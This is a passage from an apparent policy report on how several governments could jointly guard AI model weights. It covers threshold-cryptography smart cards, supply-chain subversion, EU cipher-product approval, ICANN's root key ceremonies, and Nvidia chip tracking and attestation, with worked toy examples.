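3. Once a chip has everyone's hash, it reveals its public part.
4. Each chip checks the revealed parts against the hashes and stops if any of them doesn't match.
5. The chips add the public parts to get the shared public key.

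The private key is the sum of the secret numbers, which nobody ever calculates. Myst's public parts are points on an elliptic curve. In the simpler arithmetic of powers modulo 23, the chips multiply their public parts instead, which adds the exponents:

| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 3 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| Public part | 5³ = 10 | 5⁸ = 16 | 5⁶ = 8 | 10 × 16 × 8 = 15 |

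The shared public key is 15 and the private key is 17, since 5¹⁷ also leaves 15.

Now suppose that the chips skip the hashes, and that C is subverted and announces its part last. C receives 10 and 16, whose product leaves 22. Its maker wants the shared public key to be 2, because 5² leaves 2, so the private key would also be 2. C therefore announces 21, since 22 × 21 leaves 2. It can do this without working out which power of 5 leaves 21. A and B followed the rules and contributed good randomness, but C's maker can now decrypt anything encrypted with the new key.

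Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack. The hashes prevent it because C has to commit to its number before it sees 10 or 16. If C commits to 8 and then announces 21, A and B notice the mismatch and stop. (In this tiny example, C could hash all 22 possible numbers and work out what A and B had committed to. On a real curve there are far too many.)

C can still influence the public key slightly, because it can compute the final key before it reveals its own part. It can then reject that key by faking a malfunction, which forces another attempt. By rejecting about a thousand keys, it could fix ten bits of the public key and use them to carry a hidden message. This would not give it the private key, but members should be suspicious of a module that keeps failing during key generation.

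### Decrypting and signing together

To send the message 9 to this group, the sender picks a one-time number, say 4, and calculates 5⁴, which leaves 4, and 15⁴, which leaves 2. The sender masks the message by multiplying it by 2 to get 18, then sends 4 and 18. Anyone with the private key, 17, can recover the mask because 4¹⁷ also leaves 2.

The chips do this without assembling the 17. Each raises the 4 to its own secret number, which gives 4³ = 18 for A, 4⁸ = 9 for B and 4⁶ = 2 for C. The host multiplies the three answers, gets 2, and divides 18 by it to recover the 9. A wrong answer from any chip would make the result wrong. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest that each chip could attach a zero-knowledge proof to show that its answer is correct without revealing its secret.

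Signing also needs a fresh one-time number r from each chip. Each chip publishes 5ʳ, and the host combines these values into one number, R. A hash of R and the message gives a challenge e. Each chip then returns r − x × e, where x is its secret number, and the host adds the answers. With one-time numbers of 5, 9 and 2, R is 3. Exponents wrap around at 22 here, so if e is 4, the answers are 15, 21 and 0, which add up to 14. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, 15, by confirming that 5¹⁴ × 15⁴ leaves 3, the value of R.

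A chip must never use the same one-time number, r, twice. If it answered r − 4x to one challenge and r − 7x to another, the difference would be 3x, which reveals its secret, x. Myst's cards therefore number their signatures and block repeats.

### Nine governments instead of three cards

Myst requires every chip in the group to take part. For other thresholds, Mavroudis and colleagues point to methods such as one that Torben Pedersen published in 1991. Every member acts as the dealer for a random number of its own, using the curves from Shamir's method, and the members then add up what they receive. This is how three members could create a key that any two can use:

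| | Curve | Sent to A (x = 1) | Sent to B (x = 2) | Sent to C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's contribution | 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B's contribution | 1 + 4x | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| C's contribution | 5 + x | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 9 + 7x | 16 | 23 | 30 |

Each member keeps the total of its column as its share. Any two shares determine the line 9 + 7x, which reveals the key, 9. Until two members combine their shares, nobody knows the key, because each member knows only where its own line starts.

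Members can also check that the points they received are correct. A publishes 5³ = 10 and 5² = 2, one for each coefficient in its formula. B received 7 from A, so it calculates 5⁷ = 17 and compares it with 10 × 2² = 40, which also leaves 17. The published values would also expose a dealer who secretly lowered the threshold by setting coefficients to zero, because each zero would be published as 5⁰ = 1. Even if some members set theirs to zero, the total would be random as long as one member chose properly.

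Nine governments could each supply a module and run this protocol together. Mavroudis and colleagues assume a trusted operator who chooses the chips and decides which computers may use them. In a coalition, each government would have that role only for its own module.

Members without a chip industry could build a small Myst. Mavroudis and colleagues list NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung, Infineon and Athena as smart-card manufacturers with their own factories. NXP is Dutch, Infineon is German and Samsung is South Korean, so three of Forethought's nine founding members already have a suitable company. New Zealand could split its share among cards from all three companies, so anyone who wanted to read the share would have to subvert all of them.

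However, Dutch and German intelligence told each other about the weaknesses of rigged machines for decades through the Maximator alliance. New Zealand would be safer from collusion if it added a card from a country that does not cooperate with the others, such as China. Its security officials would probably object, even though a Chinese card could reveal only its own part of the share. They would have better reason to worry that the card might stop working during a dispute.

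### How rival chips can fail together

If each chip independently has a probability p of being subverted, a group of k chips is secure with probability 1 − pᵏ. If p is 10 per cent, the chance that all the chips in a group of three are subverted is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Each extra chip cuts that chance by a factor of ten.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single cause compromises every chip at once, the risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times higher. With ten chips it is still about 2 per cent. In a six-of-nine scheme, the chance that the supplier state can read at least five of the eight other modules is about 1 in 2,300 if they are independent, but the common cause raises it to about 1 in 50. These percentages are only illustrations, and Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that a company using off-the-shelf chips can't easily estimate the real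 ones.

Chips with different brands can have a common weakness for several reasons:

- **Factories.** Many companies design chips but pay the same contract manufacturers to make them. A dishonest factory could alter several rivals' products.
- **Designs.** Using several factories doesn't help if they all make the same design. In that case, Myst protects only against changes made during manufacture. Rival designs can also contain the same licensed circuit, such as a processor core or random number generator.
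- **Code libraries.** Three differently branded RSA tokens could all have contained the Infineon library behind ROCA.
- **The host.** An intruder who controls an authorised host can't extract the key, but can ask the cards to decrypt things and read the results.

Each government's module could refuse requests that its own officials had not approved, which would limit what a single bad host could do.

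Intelligence agencies have also deliberately created common causes of failure. In the mid-1980s, a cautious government could have encrypted its messages with a Crypto AG HC-500, a Siemens T-1000/CA and a Philips PX-1000, one after another. The machines came from three well-known brands in three countries, but the NSA had designed the cipher in two of them and had a device for breaking the third. Buyers could not see the agreements behind the brands.

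### A chip that refuses to work

Myst needs all three cards in a group, so one bad card can block that group. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a card that stops working is easier to detect and replace than one that secretly leaks. Other groups can hold the same key and take over when a card wears out, but they can't help if a maker makes its cards stop working, because all 40 groups contain a card from that maker.

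Copying a key to a spare group could also expose it if each card simply passed its share to one card in the new group. Maker A's cards might then hold different shares in the two groups, and A could gradually collect them all. Myst's cards instead split each share again and send a piece to every card in the new group, so shares from different groups cannot be combined to recover the key. A coalition that replaced its modules over the years would have to take the same precaution.

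A six-of-nine scheme still works with three modules missing, but several makers or governments might refuse at the same time. Cryptography offers only limited protection against this. Brandão and Peralta note that a design may deliberately let an attacker abort the procedure because this makes secrecy and correct results easier to achieve.

### The protocol, the code and the constants

Modules from nine countries would still have to follow the same mathematical procedure, and Myst's had a flaw. To speed up signing, the host collected thousands of the cards' one-time public values in advance. Dufka, Sedlacek and Švenda (2022) report in *SHINE* that this shortcut was vulnerable to an attack published in 2019. If an attacker sees the honest cards' values for many signatures at once before choosing its own, it can combine the cards' responses into a valid signature on a message nobody approved.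 Myst's host combines the values, so a malicious host could do this even if every card were honest.

Mavroudis and colleagues had published a security proof, but it covered only a small fixed number of signatures. The attack does not reveal the private key or affect decryption. It would matter if the modules signed software updates or records of what each government had approved. The cards can prevent the attack by signing one message at a time, or by committing to their one-time values before revealing them, as they already do when generating a key.

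All of Myst's cards also run the same program. In his slides, Mavroudis advises people who build their own version to review the code because it is a "single point of failure". A card's certificate doesn't normally cover a program loaded onto it later, so the paper is too optimistic in arguing that Myst needs no certification of its own because its cards are already certified.

Governments could reduce this risk by having separate teams write the program from the published protocol. A bug in the German version would then expose the German share but not the others. The protection is incomplete because programmers working from the same document often misread the same difficult passage.

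Dufka and colleagues studied whether devices running different signing protocols could work together. They found that some combinations work if a go-between, which nobody has to trust, translates the messages. They tested their own protocol, SHINE, on five smart card models. If nine governments chose several compatible protocols, a mathematical flaw in one might not affect all of them.

Reproducible builds address a different problem, which is whether a program matches its published source code. Two people who compile the same code can get slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so each government can compile the code itself and check that the result has the same hash as the program it received. If Juniper had published its source code and used reproducible builds, the intruders would have had to put their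 new constant in the published code, where anyone could see it.

A reproducible build does not show what a module runs, because a dishonest maker could design a chip that reports the correct hash and runs something else. But this would affect only that maker's chips, and Myst can tolerate that kind of subversion.

The members would also need to agree on constants, including the elliptic curve and its starting point. Myst uses P-256, a curve that NIST published. Some governments may prefer a different curve because of Dual_EC_DRBG, and Mavroudis and colleagues say that replacing P-256 is trivial.

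### Reverse firewalls and split generators

Myst doesn't try to stop a subverted chip from leaking, because the chip never holds enough of the key to reveal it. A government that has to use a single foreign module needs another kind of protection. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) proposed a cryptographic reverse firewall, a machine that sits between a suspect device and the outside world and alters its messages. They showed how to convert any protocol into one in which such a firewall prevents a tampered machine from leaking secrets to an eavesdropper. The firewall develops the same idea as Desmedt's active warden.

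In the earlier example, the sender's device chose the one-time number behind the encrypted message, 4 and 18. A subverted device could have chosen that one-time number to carry stolen bits. The firewall picks a random number of its own, say 5. It multiplies the 4 by 5⁵ = 20 and the 18 by 15⁵ = 7, which gives 11 and 11. The new pair still decrypts to 9, but any bits the device hid in the old pair are gone. The firewall needs only the public key, so it holds no secrets that could leak. Several governments could put their firewalls in a row, and one honest firewall would be enough to remove the hidden bits.

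In *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen extended the idea to calculations that several parties perform together. They note that researchers typically assume a subverted device still does its job correctly. That assumption does not cover a module that refuses to answer.

In *Cliptography* (2015), Russell, Tang and colleagues considered makers who subvert the basic algorithms themselves, including the one that generates keys. Their later design, in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary* (2017), divides the software into small parts that run separately and that a tester can check against their specifications. To produce randomness, it runs two generators in isolation so that neither can steer the result, and a trusted step combines and hashes their outputs.

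This design still depends on honest testing and on the combining step. That step is small enough to run on a chip as simple as the 6502 in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector, and inspectors could examine the whole circuit. A country with no chip industry might be able to build the combiner and the firewall itself, even if it had to import the rest of its module.

### NIST's threshold call and what is on sale

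Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes is more open than the process that produced Dual_EC_DRBG. Each team must submit a technical description, open-source code, test results and a list of relevant patents for public analysis. By mid-October 2026, NIST had held all three rounds of preview talks and posted 60 proposals. About two-thirds concern signatures. Only seven include public-key encryption, which a coalition would need to share control of weights. Some of those seven are meant to resist quantum computers, unlike Myst's elliptic-curve encryption. One team previewed a threshold version of HAWK in a document dated September, two months after HAWK's designers withdrew the original scheme.

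Three proposals cover threshold versions of ordinary ciphers such as AES. Threshold versions could in principle decrypt the weights without any machine holding the file's key. But AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so a 5.6-terabyte file would take 350 billion joint calculations between modules in different countries. The decrypted weights would also still appear on the machine that runs the model.

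A scheme in which any six of nine members can decrypt has to stay secure when five of them collude. The call labels this a "dishonest majority". Such schemes are usually harder to design than schemes that assume most participants are honest.

NIST's threshold call may not lead directly to a standard. *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026) describes the process as a way to collect reference material, not a competition to select a standard. Brandão's January timetable set 19 October as the deadline for complete submissions and anticipated a report in about 2027. NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks, so the report may come later than planned.

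Some companies already sell threshold signing. CRoCS's presentation *A Threshold Signature Protocol Implementation via JavaCard API* (2023) mentions cryptocurrency wallets and Smart-ID, a European system for authentication and signatures. It also describes a smart-card version of FROST, a signature protocol that works with any threshold and so, unlike Myst, doesn't require every card to take part.

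Conventional HSMs commonly let an owner require several officials, each with a smart card, to approve a sensitive operation. This divides the permission to use a key, but the whole key is still inside one maker's device. Joint decryption by HSMs from rival makers is not yet a standard feature that a government can order. A coalition that wanted it in 2026 would have to commission much of the software and pay for its own evaluation.

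## EU cipher approval and the internet's root key ceremonies

Until someone sells such a device, states that share a secret will probably depend on modules from a single maker. Two existing arrangements are meant to make that safer. The European Union has a second member state examine a cipher product before the product protects EU secrets. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, buys commercial HSMs and has volunteers from many countries watch each use of its most important key.

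### Two governments test each product

Council Decision 2013/488/EU, which governs the EU's classified information, requires two evaluations of a cipher product. The member state that evaluates it first, usually the maker's own, is the producing state. A second-party evaluation follows, in which a qualified authority from a member state that did not design or build the product tests it again. The Council of the EU's *IA Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process for Cryptographic Products* (2026), adopted in April, sets out the steps:

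1. The producing state's cipher authority approves the product for national use.
2. A qualified authority in another member state evaluates it, then sends a report and a letter of recommendation to the Council's secretariat.
3. The member states have two weeks to comment in a specialist security committee and another two weeks in the main one.
4. The Council approves the product, and the secretariat adds it to a public list.

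NATO's evaluation agency worked for the whole alliance when it approved Aroflex, whereas a second-party evaluator works for one government. That government has its own secrets to protect and often its own cipher industry, so the evaluator has good reason to look for weaknesses in another country's product. This partly answers the Swiss argument for buying at home, because a government can buy abroad and have a competitor of the supplier check the purchase. However, the competitor also has a motive to conceal any weakness it finds, because it could use it against other buyers.

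The value of the test also depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see. Someone with the source code and circuit drawings can find much more than someone with a finished sample and a manual. The policy leaves the evaluator's level of access to separate guidelines, IASG 2-02. The other member states automatically receive only the letter of recommendation, but they can request the full report.

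### Five countries do the checking

The Council of the EU's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2026), from January, has 59 entries, some of which are successive versions of one product. Sixteen may protect information up to the level SECRET, two up to CONFIDENTIAL, and 41 only RESTRICTED, the lowest level. Only five of the EU's 27 members acted as second evaluator:

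| Member state | Products evaluated first | Products evaluated second |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 13 | 19 |
| France | 11 | 12 |
| Sweden | 3 | 5 |
| Italy | 1 | 8 |
| Czech Republic | 1 | 0 |
| Spain | 1 | 0 |

Germany was one of the two evaluators for 44 of the 59 products. The 22 member states that don't evaluate products can object to an approval, but they would need cryptologists who could work through an evaluation report in a few weeks. Most probably rely on the judgement of the five that do.

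Four of those five (all except Italy) belonged to Maximator, the alliance whose members told each other how rigged cipher machines worked. For 48 of the 59 products, both evaluators come from Maximator countries. This doesn't show that today's evaluators collude, and their governments would put their own secrets at risk by approving a weak product. But Maximator read the messages of Belgium, a fellow member of the European Community. A coalition that copied the EU's rule should choose a second evaluator from outside the supplier state's intelligence alliances. If an American company built the modules, for example, a South Korean evaluation would be a stronger check than a British one.

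One entry on the list seems to break the rule. Färist Mobile, a phone encryption system, has Spain as its first evaluator and Sweden, the home country of its maker Tutus, as its second. The list may simply have the two in the wrong order.

The EU's public list includes only two HSMs, a French one that Germany checked and a German one that the Netherlands checked. Both are approved only for RESTRICTED information, so a coalition would find nothing on the list suitable for protecting its most valuable secret. The EU also keeps a classified list of special-purpose products, which may include stronger ones.

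### After the approval

The approval procedure does not require anyone to compare the units that buyers receive with the one that the evaluators tested. A buyer with the right expertise could make this comparison, but the states that most need outside evaluators are the least likely to have that expertise.

Software updates widen the gap. Some approvals cover a range of versions, such as every sub-version of one German workstation's 3.5 software from 3.5.4.3 onwards. This lets users install security fixes quickly, but an approval can then cover code written after the evaluation. Juniper's customers received the intruders' constant in a routine update of this kind.

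The producing state also has most of the control over the response to security risks. Under the Council of the EU's policy, that state's cipher authority alone assesses whether a risk is urgent enough to change a product's approval. The Council's security committee can recommend a change, but only in exceptional cases and after consulting the producing state. If the producing state had planted the weakness, the other members would therefore have to consult that state before they could withdraw the product.

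A member state or EU body that urgently needs a product that hasn't passed the second evaluation, including one from outside the EU, can request an interim approval, normally for up to 12 months. The applicant must explain why no approved product will do, how it will manage the risk, and who generates the keys. The EU keeps these approvals secret.

Approvals can end for political reasons too. The Council of the EU's *List of Approved Cryptographic Products with completed Second-Party Evaluation* (2020) warned that some products would lose their approval when the Brexit transition period ended. A coalition should expect a similar problem if it loses a member that builds or evaluates its modules.

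### The key at the root of the naming system

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A forged answer can send someone to a fake website, so an extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. A signature from the root of the system authenticates the key of .org, and a signature from .org authenticates the key of example.org. A computer that already has the root's public key can therefore check the whole chain.

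The root uses two keys. Verisign, an American company, signs the root's data every day with a working key. The root key signs only the working key, so it can stay locked away for most of the year. ICANN keeps the root key in HSMs in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and publishes the procedures under the name of its IANA service.

Each site has seven crypto officers, and any three must present their credentials before the HSM will sign. Another seven people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore that key. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, these 21 people come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe, and three are from the United States. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign may serve. The representatives are members of the technical community and do not act for their governments,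 so the arrangement is not a treaty between states.

The three-of-seven rule offers less protection than it appears to. The officers hold keys to safe deposit boxes, but their credentials stay in the boxes, in the same building as the HSM. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each site to store everything needed to activate its HSMs. The policy, which is public, also sets the PIN of every smartcard to 11223344. Someone who took control of a site and had time to force open the safes and boxes would not need the officers. Both sites are in the United States, so a coalition worried about its host country would want members to take their credentials home.

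### A ceremony in Culpeper

ICANN holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the two sites, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, one of the crypto officers. A ceremony in May 2022 took 14 people six hours and followed a 54-page script. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the main steps. The staff take the equipment out of the safes and start a laptop from a separate copy of its operating system. The officers' credentials activate the HSM. Verisign's request arrives on a USB stick, and the signing program checks it and displays the keys and dates before the HSM signs.

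One session produces signatures for the whole next quarter. Each is valid for at most 21 days, and the periods overlap. In late 2022, for example, one signature covered 1 to 22 October and the next covered 11 October to 1 November. A signature stolen in advance would be useful only for a short time.

The latest ceremony, on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, signed Verisign's working key for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, recordings from three cameras, the computer's logs, and the laptop's operating system with its hash. Anyone can check that the published software matches the hash and that the people in the room followed the script. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a community representative explains that the signing takes place before witnesses to build and maintain public trust. Auditors examine the controls each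 year, and IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

### When the HSM maker quit

In April 2023 ICANN learned that the maker of its HSM, the Keyper, was stopping production and leaving the business, with no successor product. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that the Keyper could not export its key to another company's device. That restriction protects the key from thieves, but it also tied ICANN to the manufacturer. ICANN could not change the device without creating a new key, and every computer that relied on the old key had to switch to the new one.

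ICANN generated a new key on the old hardware later that month, as it had already planned, but never used it. In February 2024 it chose the Luna USB HSM 7 from the French company Thales. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) says the runner-up came from Utimaco, the German maker of one of the two HSMs on the EU's list. Both were suitable, but ICANN preferred the Luna's built-in screen and backup method. The selection criteria included certification, the ability to keep a key without power, and a maker with a solid reputation, but not access to the source code or circuit design.

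The change from the Keyper to the Luna involved some compromises. The Keyper was certified at Level 4, the highest, while the Luna was a candidate for Level 3 of the newer standard. ICANN considered the main difference to be that a Level 4 device monitors for intrusion even when switched off, which requires constant power. It decided it would respond to a break-in the same way at either level. The Luna also uses one key for both authorisation and backups, so credentials from Virginia work in California, and only the locks on the deposit boxes now tie an officer to one site.

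ICANN decided it could generate the new root key before the Luna had finished certification, as long as the certificate arrived before the key came into use. It considered this a low risk "given the vendor's reputation", a reason Crypto AG's customers could also have given for trusting their machines.

Staff generated the key in Virginia in April 2024 and copied it to the HSMs in California at a ceremony that July, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024). They published it in January 2025 to allow time for computers worldwide to install it. The new key replaced the old one on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after ICANN learned that it would need a new device. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN completed the change as planned but was assessing reports of some affected systems. IANA plans to revoke the old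 key on 11 January 2027, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

Verisign had also used the Keyper. It moved its working key to a Thales HSM on 1 July 2025, according to *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025). Both of the root's keys therefore moved from one shared supplier to another. A different organisation operates each key, but a weakness in code common to both Thales products could expose both keys.

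A coalition with a key for AI weights could replace a failing supplier similarly, by decrypting the weights and re-encrypting them under a key in new modules. It would need six of its nine members to agree while at least six of the old modules still worked. But it could not revoke the old key as ICANN can, because that key would still decrypt earlier copies of the encrypted file.

### What the witnesses take on trust

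The ceremony provides good evidence about people and procedures. An insider would find it hard to sign an extra request, swap the laptop's software, or replace an HSM between ceremonies without leaving traces in the recordings, the logs or the numbered tamper-evident bags. The signatures and the root's public key are published, so anyone can check the signatures and test the key for known flaws such as Infineon's. The root's RSA signatures are deterministic, so the HSM can't hide bits of the private key in them.

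The witnesses can't see inside the HSM. ICANN also films acceptance tests of its HSMs, but testing a working device can't show how its sealed circuit produces random numbers. IANA's policy requires key generation to comply with the American FIPS standard, but beyond that IANA trusts the manufacturer's random number generator.

If the generator had only 2⁴⁰ possible starting values, as in the earlier example, the ceremony would look normal. The HSM would create a valid key, the officers would activate it correctly, and every signature would pass. But the maker could work out the private key without access to the HSM and forge the root's signatures. Sixteen clean audits would not have revealed the problem, because the staff would have followed every rule.

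Outsiders could detect such a generator if they had enough of its keys. Suppose it reuses a prime, so that one public key is 77 (7 × 11) and another is 91 (7 × 13). Real keys are too large to factor individually, but a computer can quickly find a prime that two of them share, which breaks both. If the generator had 2⁴⁰ starting values, a repeat would become more likely than not after about 1.2 million keys. ICANN has generated only four root keys since 2010, on two makers' devices. Researchers might collect enough keys from other customers of the same HSM, but these wouldn't help if the maker had given each device a different hidden number.

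The EU's second evaluator would have a much better chance. With access to the code and the circuit, it should notice that only 40 random bits enter the generator. It would probably reject Dual_EC_DRBG today, though before 2007 it would have had to find the trapdoor itself. It would be less likely to find altered doping, and it would miss any weakness that the maker added only to a particular customer's units.

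### Letting witnesses contribute to the key

A ceremony could make a predictable generator harmless without anyone opening the HSM, if the people in the room supplied some of the randomness. They would also need to confirm that the HSM had used it. Elliptic-curve keys allow a simple check, which works like this with powers modulo 23:

1. The HSM picks a secret number, 7, and publishes 5⁷ = 17. Its maker can predict the 7.
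2. A witness rolls dice to choose another secret number, 4, and enters it into the HSM.
3. The HSM adds the two to get its private key, 11, and publishes the public key, 5¹¹ = 22.
4. The witness calculates 5⁴ = 4 on a separate computer and multiplies it by 17. The result is 68, which also leaves 22.

If the HSM had ignored the dice, its public key would not have matched. The maker knows the 7 but not the 4, so it can't calculate the private key. Nine governments could each contribute a number this way, and one honest, secret contribution would be enough. The witnesses would have to destroy their numbers afterwards and trust the computers they used for the check, but those could be simple machines brought from home.

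Under its policy, IANA does not ask its representatives to do this, and the check would be more complicated for the RSA key that the root uses. The HSM would also still hold the whole private key, which a subverted device could leak by radio or reveal to a visiting technician. Someone would have to inspect the unit itself to catch that, but neither the EU's procedure nor ICANN's requires anyone to open the device that will hold the key.

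## Nvidia's chips in China and designs for trusted AI hardware

Sharing a key protects model weights only until somebody uses it. To run a model, processors must do arithmetic on its unencrypted weights, so a subverted processor or server could copy them even if six of nine governments had properly approved the decryption. The members could build their key modules from several makers' chips, as Myst does, but they would have much less choice of AI processors. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run advanced models, and in 2025 the Chinese government questioned the company about whether someone abroad could track those chips and switch them off.

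### China's questions about the H20

The suspicion began with American attempts to stop chip smuggling. In May 2025, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported high-end chips to have "security mechanisms" that detect diversion. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) reports that Senator Tom Cotton proposed mandatory location checks for export-controlled AI chips that month.

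Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking, as well as unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely.

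Neither was evidence about the H20 itself, such as a suspicious circuit or a recorded signal. Nvidia could have the technology without having put it in this chip, and the bills suggest that tracking was not yet standard. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports a stronger claim from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown". The newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs".

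Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA encryption chip that gave the government a way to obtain users' keys and turned out to have serious flaws. The takeover of Juniper's firewalls would have been an even better example. But a good argument against building backdoors doesn't show that a company has built none, and Omnisec had also denied any link to intelligence services.

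It is hard to see what proof Nvidia could have offered. It could have shown Chinese experts its design files, at great commercial risk, but they would still have had to confirm that the chips matched the files. That would be hard because an AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, much smaller than those on the chips that researchers have managed to check under a microscope.

China acted without waiting for proof. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the authorities sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, but the advice made sense as a precaution. It resembles the Swiss committee's rule against buying foreign encryption, and China's chip industry makes such a rule at least partly workable.

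On 13 August 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had put trackers in shipments of AI chips to catch diversions to China. The headline appears in the Hoover Institution's news digest *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*. Because these trackers travelled with the shipments, they do not support the claim about a backdoor in the H20.

### Nvidia begins to require tracking

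In January 2026 the United States began considering individual applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

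A supplier can therefore cut off a foreign buyer without a hidden switch, but the chips that Nvidia had already delivered would keep working. A remote kill switch could disable those chips too, so it could stop a coalition's models in a day even if the coalition owned enough processors to survive an embargo for some years.

Meanwhile, the American chip industry was resisting the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 its trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond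 to requests for comment.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Department of Commerce, and it already covered more than 100,000 processors. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the programme is a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

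This does not contradict the 2025 denial, because customers know they are running Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia describes it as a way to verify chips and does not mention switching them off. But in 2025 Reber defended optional software "controlled by the user", and for these customers the software will no longer be optional. A buyer who confirmed in 2025 that Nvidia's chips contained no tracking would have learned little about what Nvidia would require a year later.

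Three days after Nvidia's announcement, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

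The Act might not require a new circuit in each chip. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or physical. Periodic inspections would count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that smugglers could hide chips before an inspection unless it came at random or on short notice. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the original bill left room for later measures, including remote kill switches.

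The March text applies to chips exported to any foreign country, including allies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". If the Act becomes law, a coalition with data centres in several countries would have to accept American location checks on most of its processors. China's 2025 accusations about the H20 lacked evidence, but its concern about the direction of American policy was reasonable.

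### Proving where a chip is

Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In general, delay puts an upper limit on distance because light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number and gets the chip's answer 2 milliseconds later, the signals have travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A slow connection makes a chip seem farther away than it is. Only a radio link, which is faster than fibre, can make it seem closer, and the effect is small.

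The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to show whether a chip is in the right building.

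The answer also has to come from the chip itself. Otherwise a smuggler could send the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply. A reliable check therefore requires each chip to sign the random number with a private key stored inside it, and the maker to state which keys are genuine. Systems that protect weights during use depend on the same kind of key.

### How the maker's key vouches for a chip

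Confidential computing encrypts a program's data in memory and isolates the program from the rest of the machine, so that even the server's administrators can't read it. Before sending such a program any secrets, a distant user can check it through remote attestation. For a coalition, the process could work like this:

1. At the factory, the maker gives each chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
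2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads.
3. Each government sends a random number. The chip signs these numbers together with the hashes and a new public key for this session.
4. The governments check the signature against the maker's certificate and compare the hashes with those of the software they approved.
5. If at least six are satisfied, their modules encrypt their partial results with the session's public key. Only the approved program can then combine them and open the weights.

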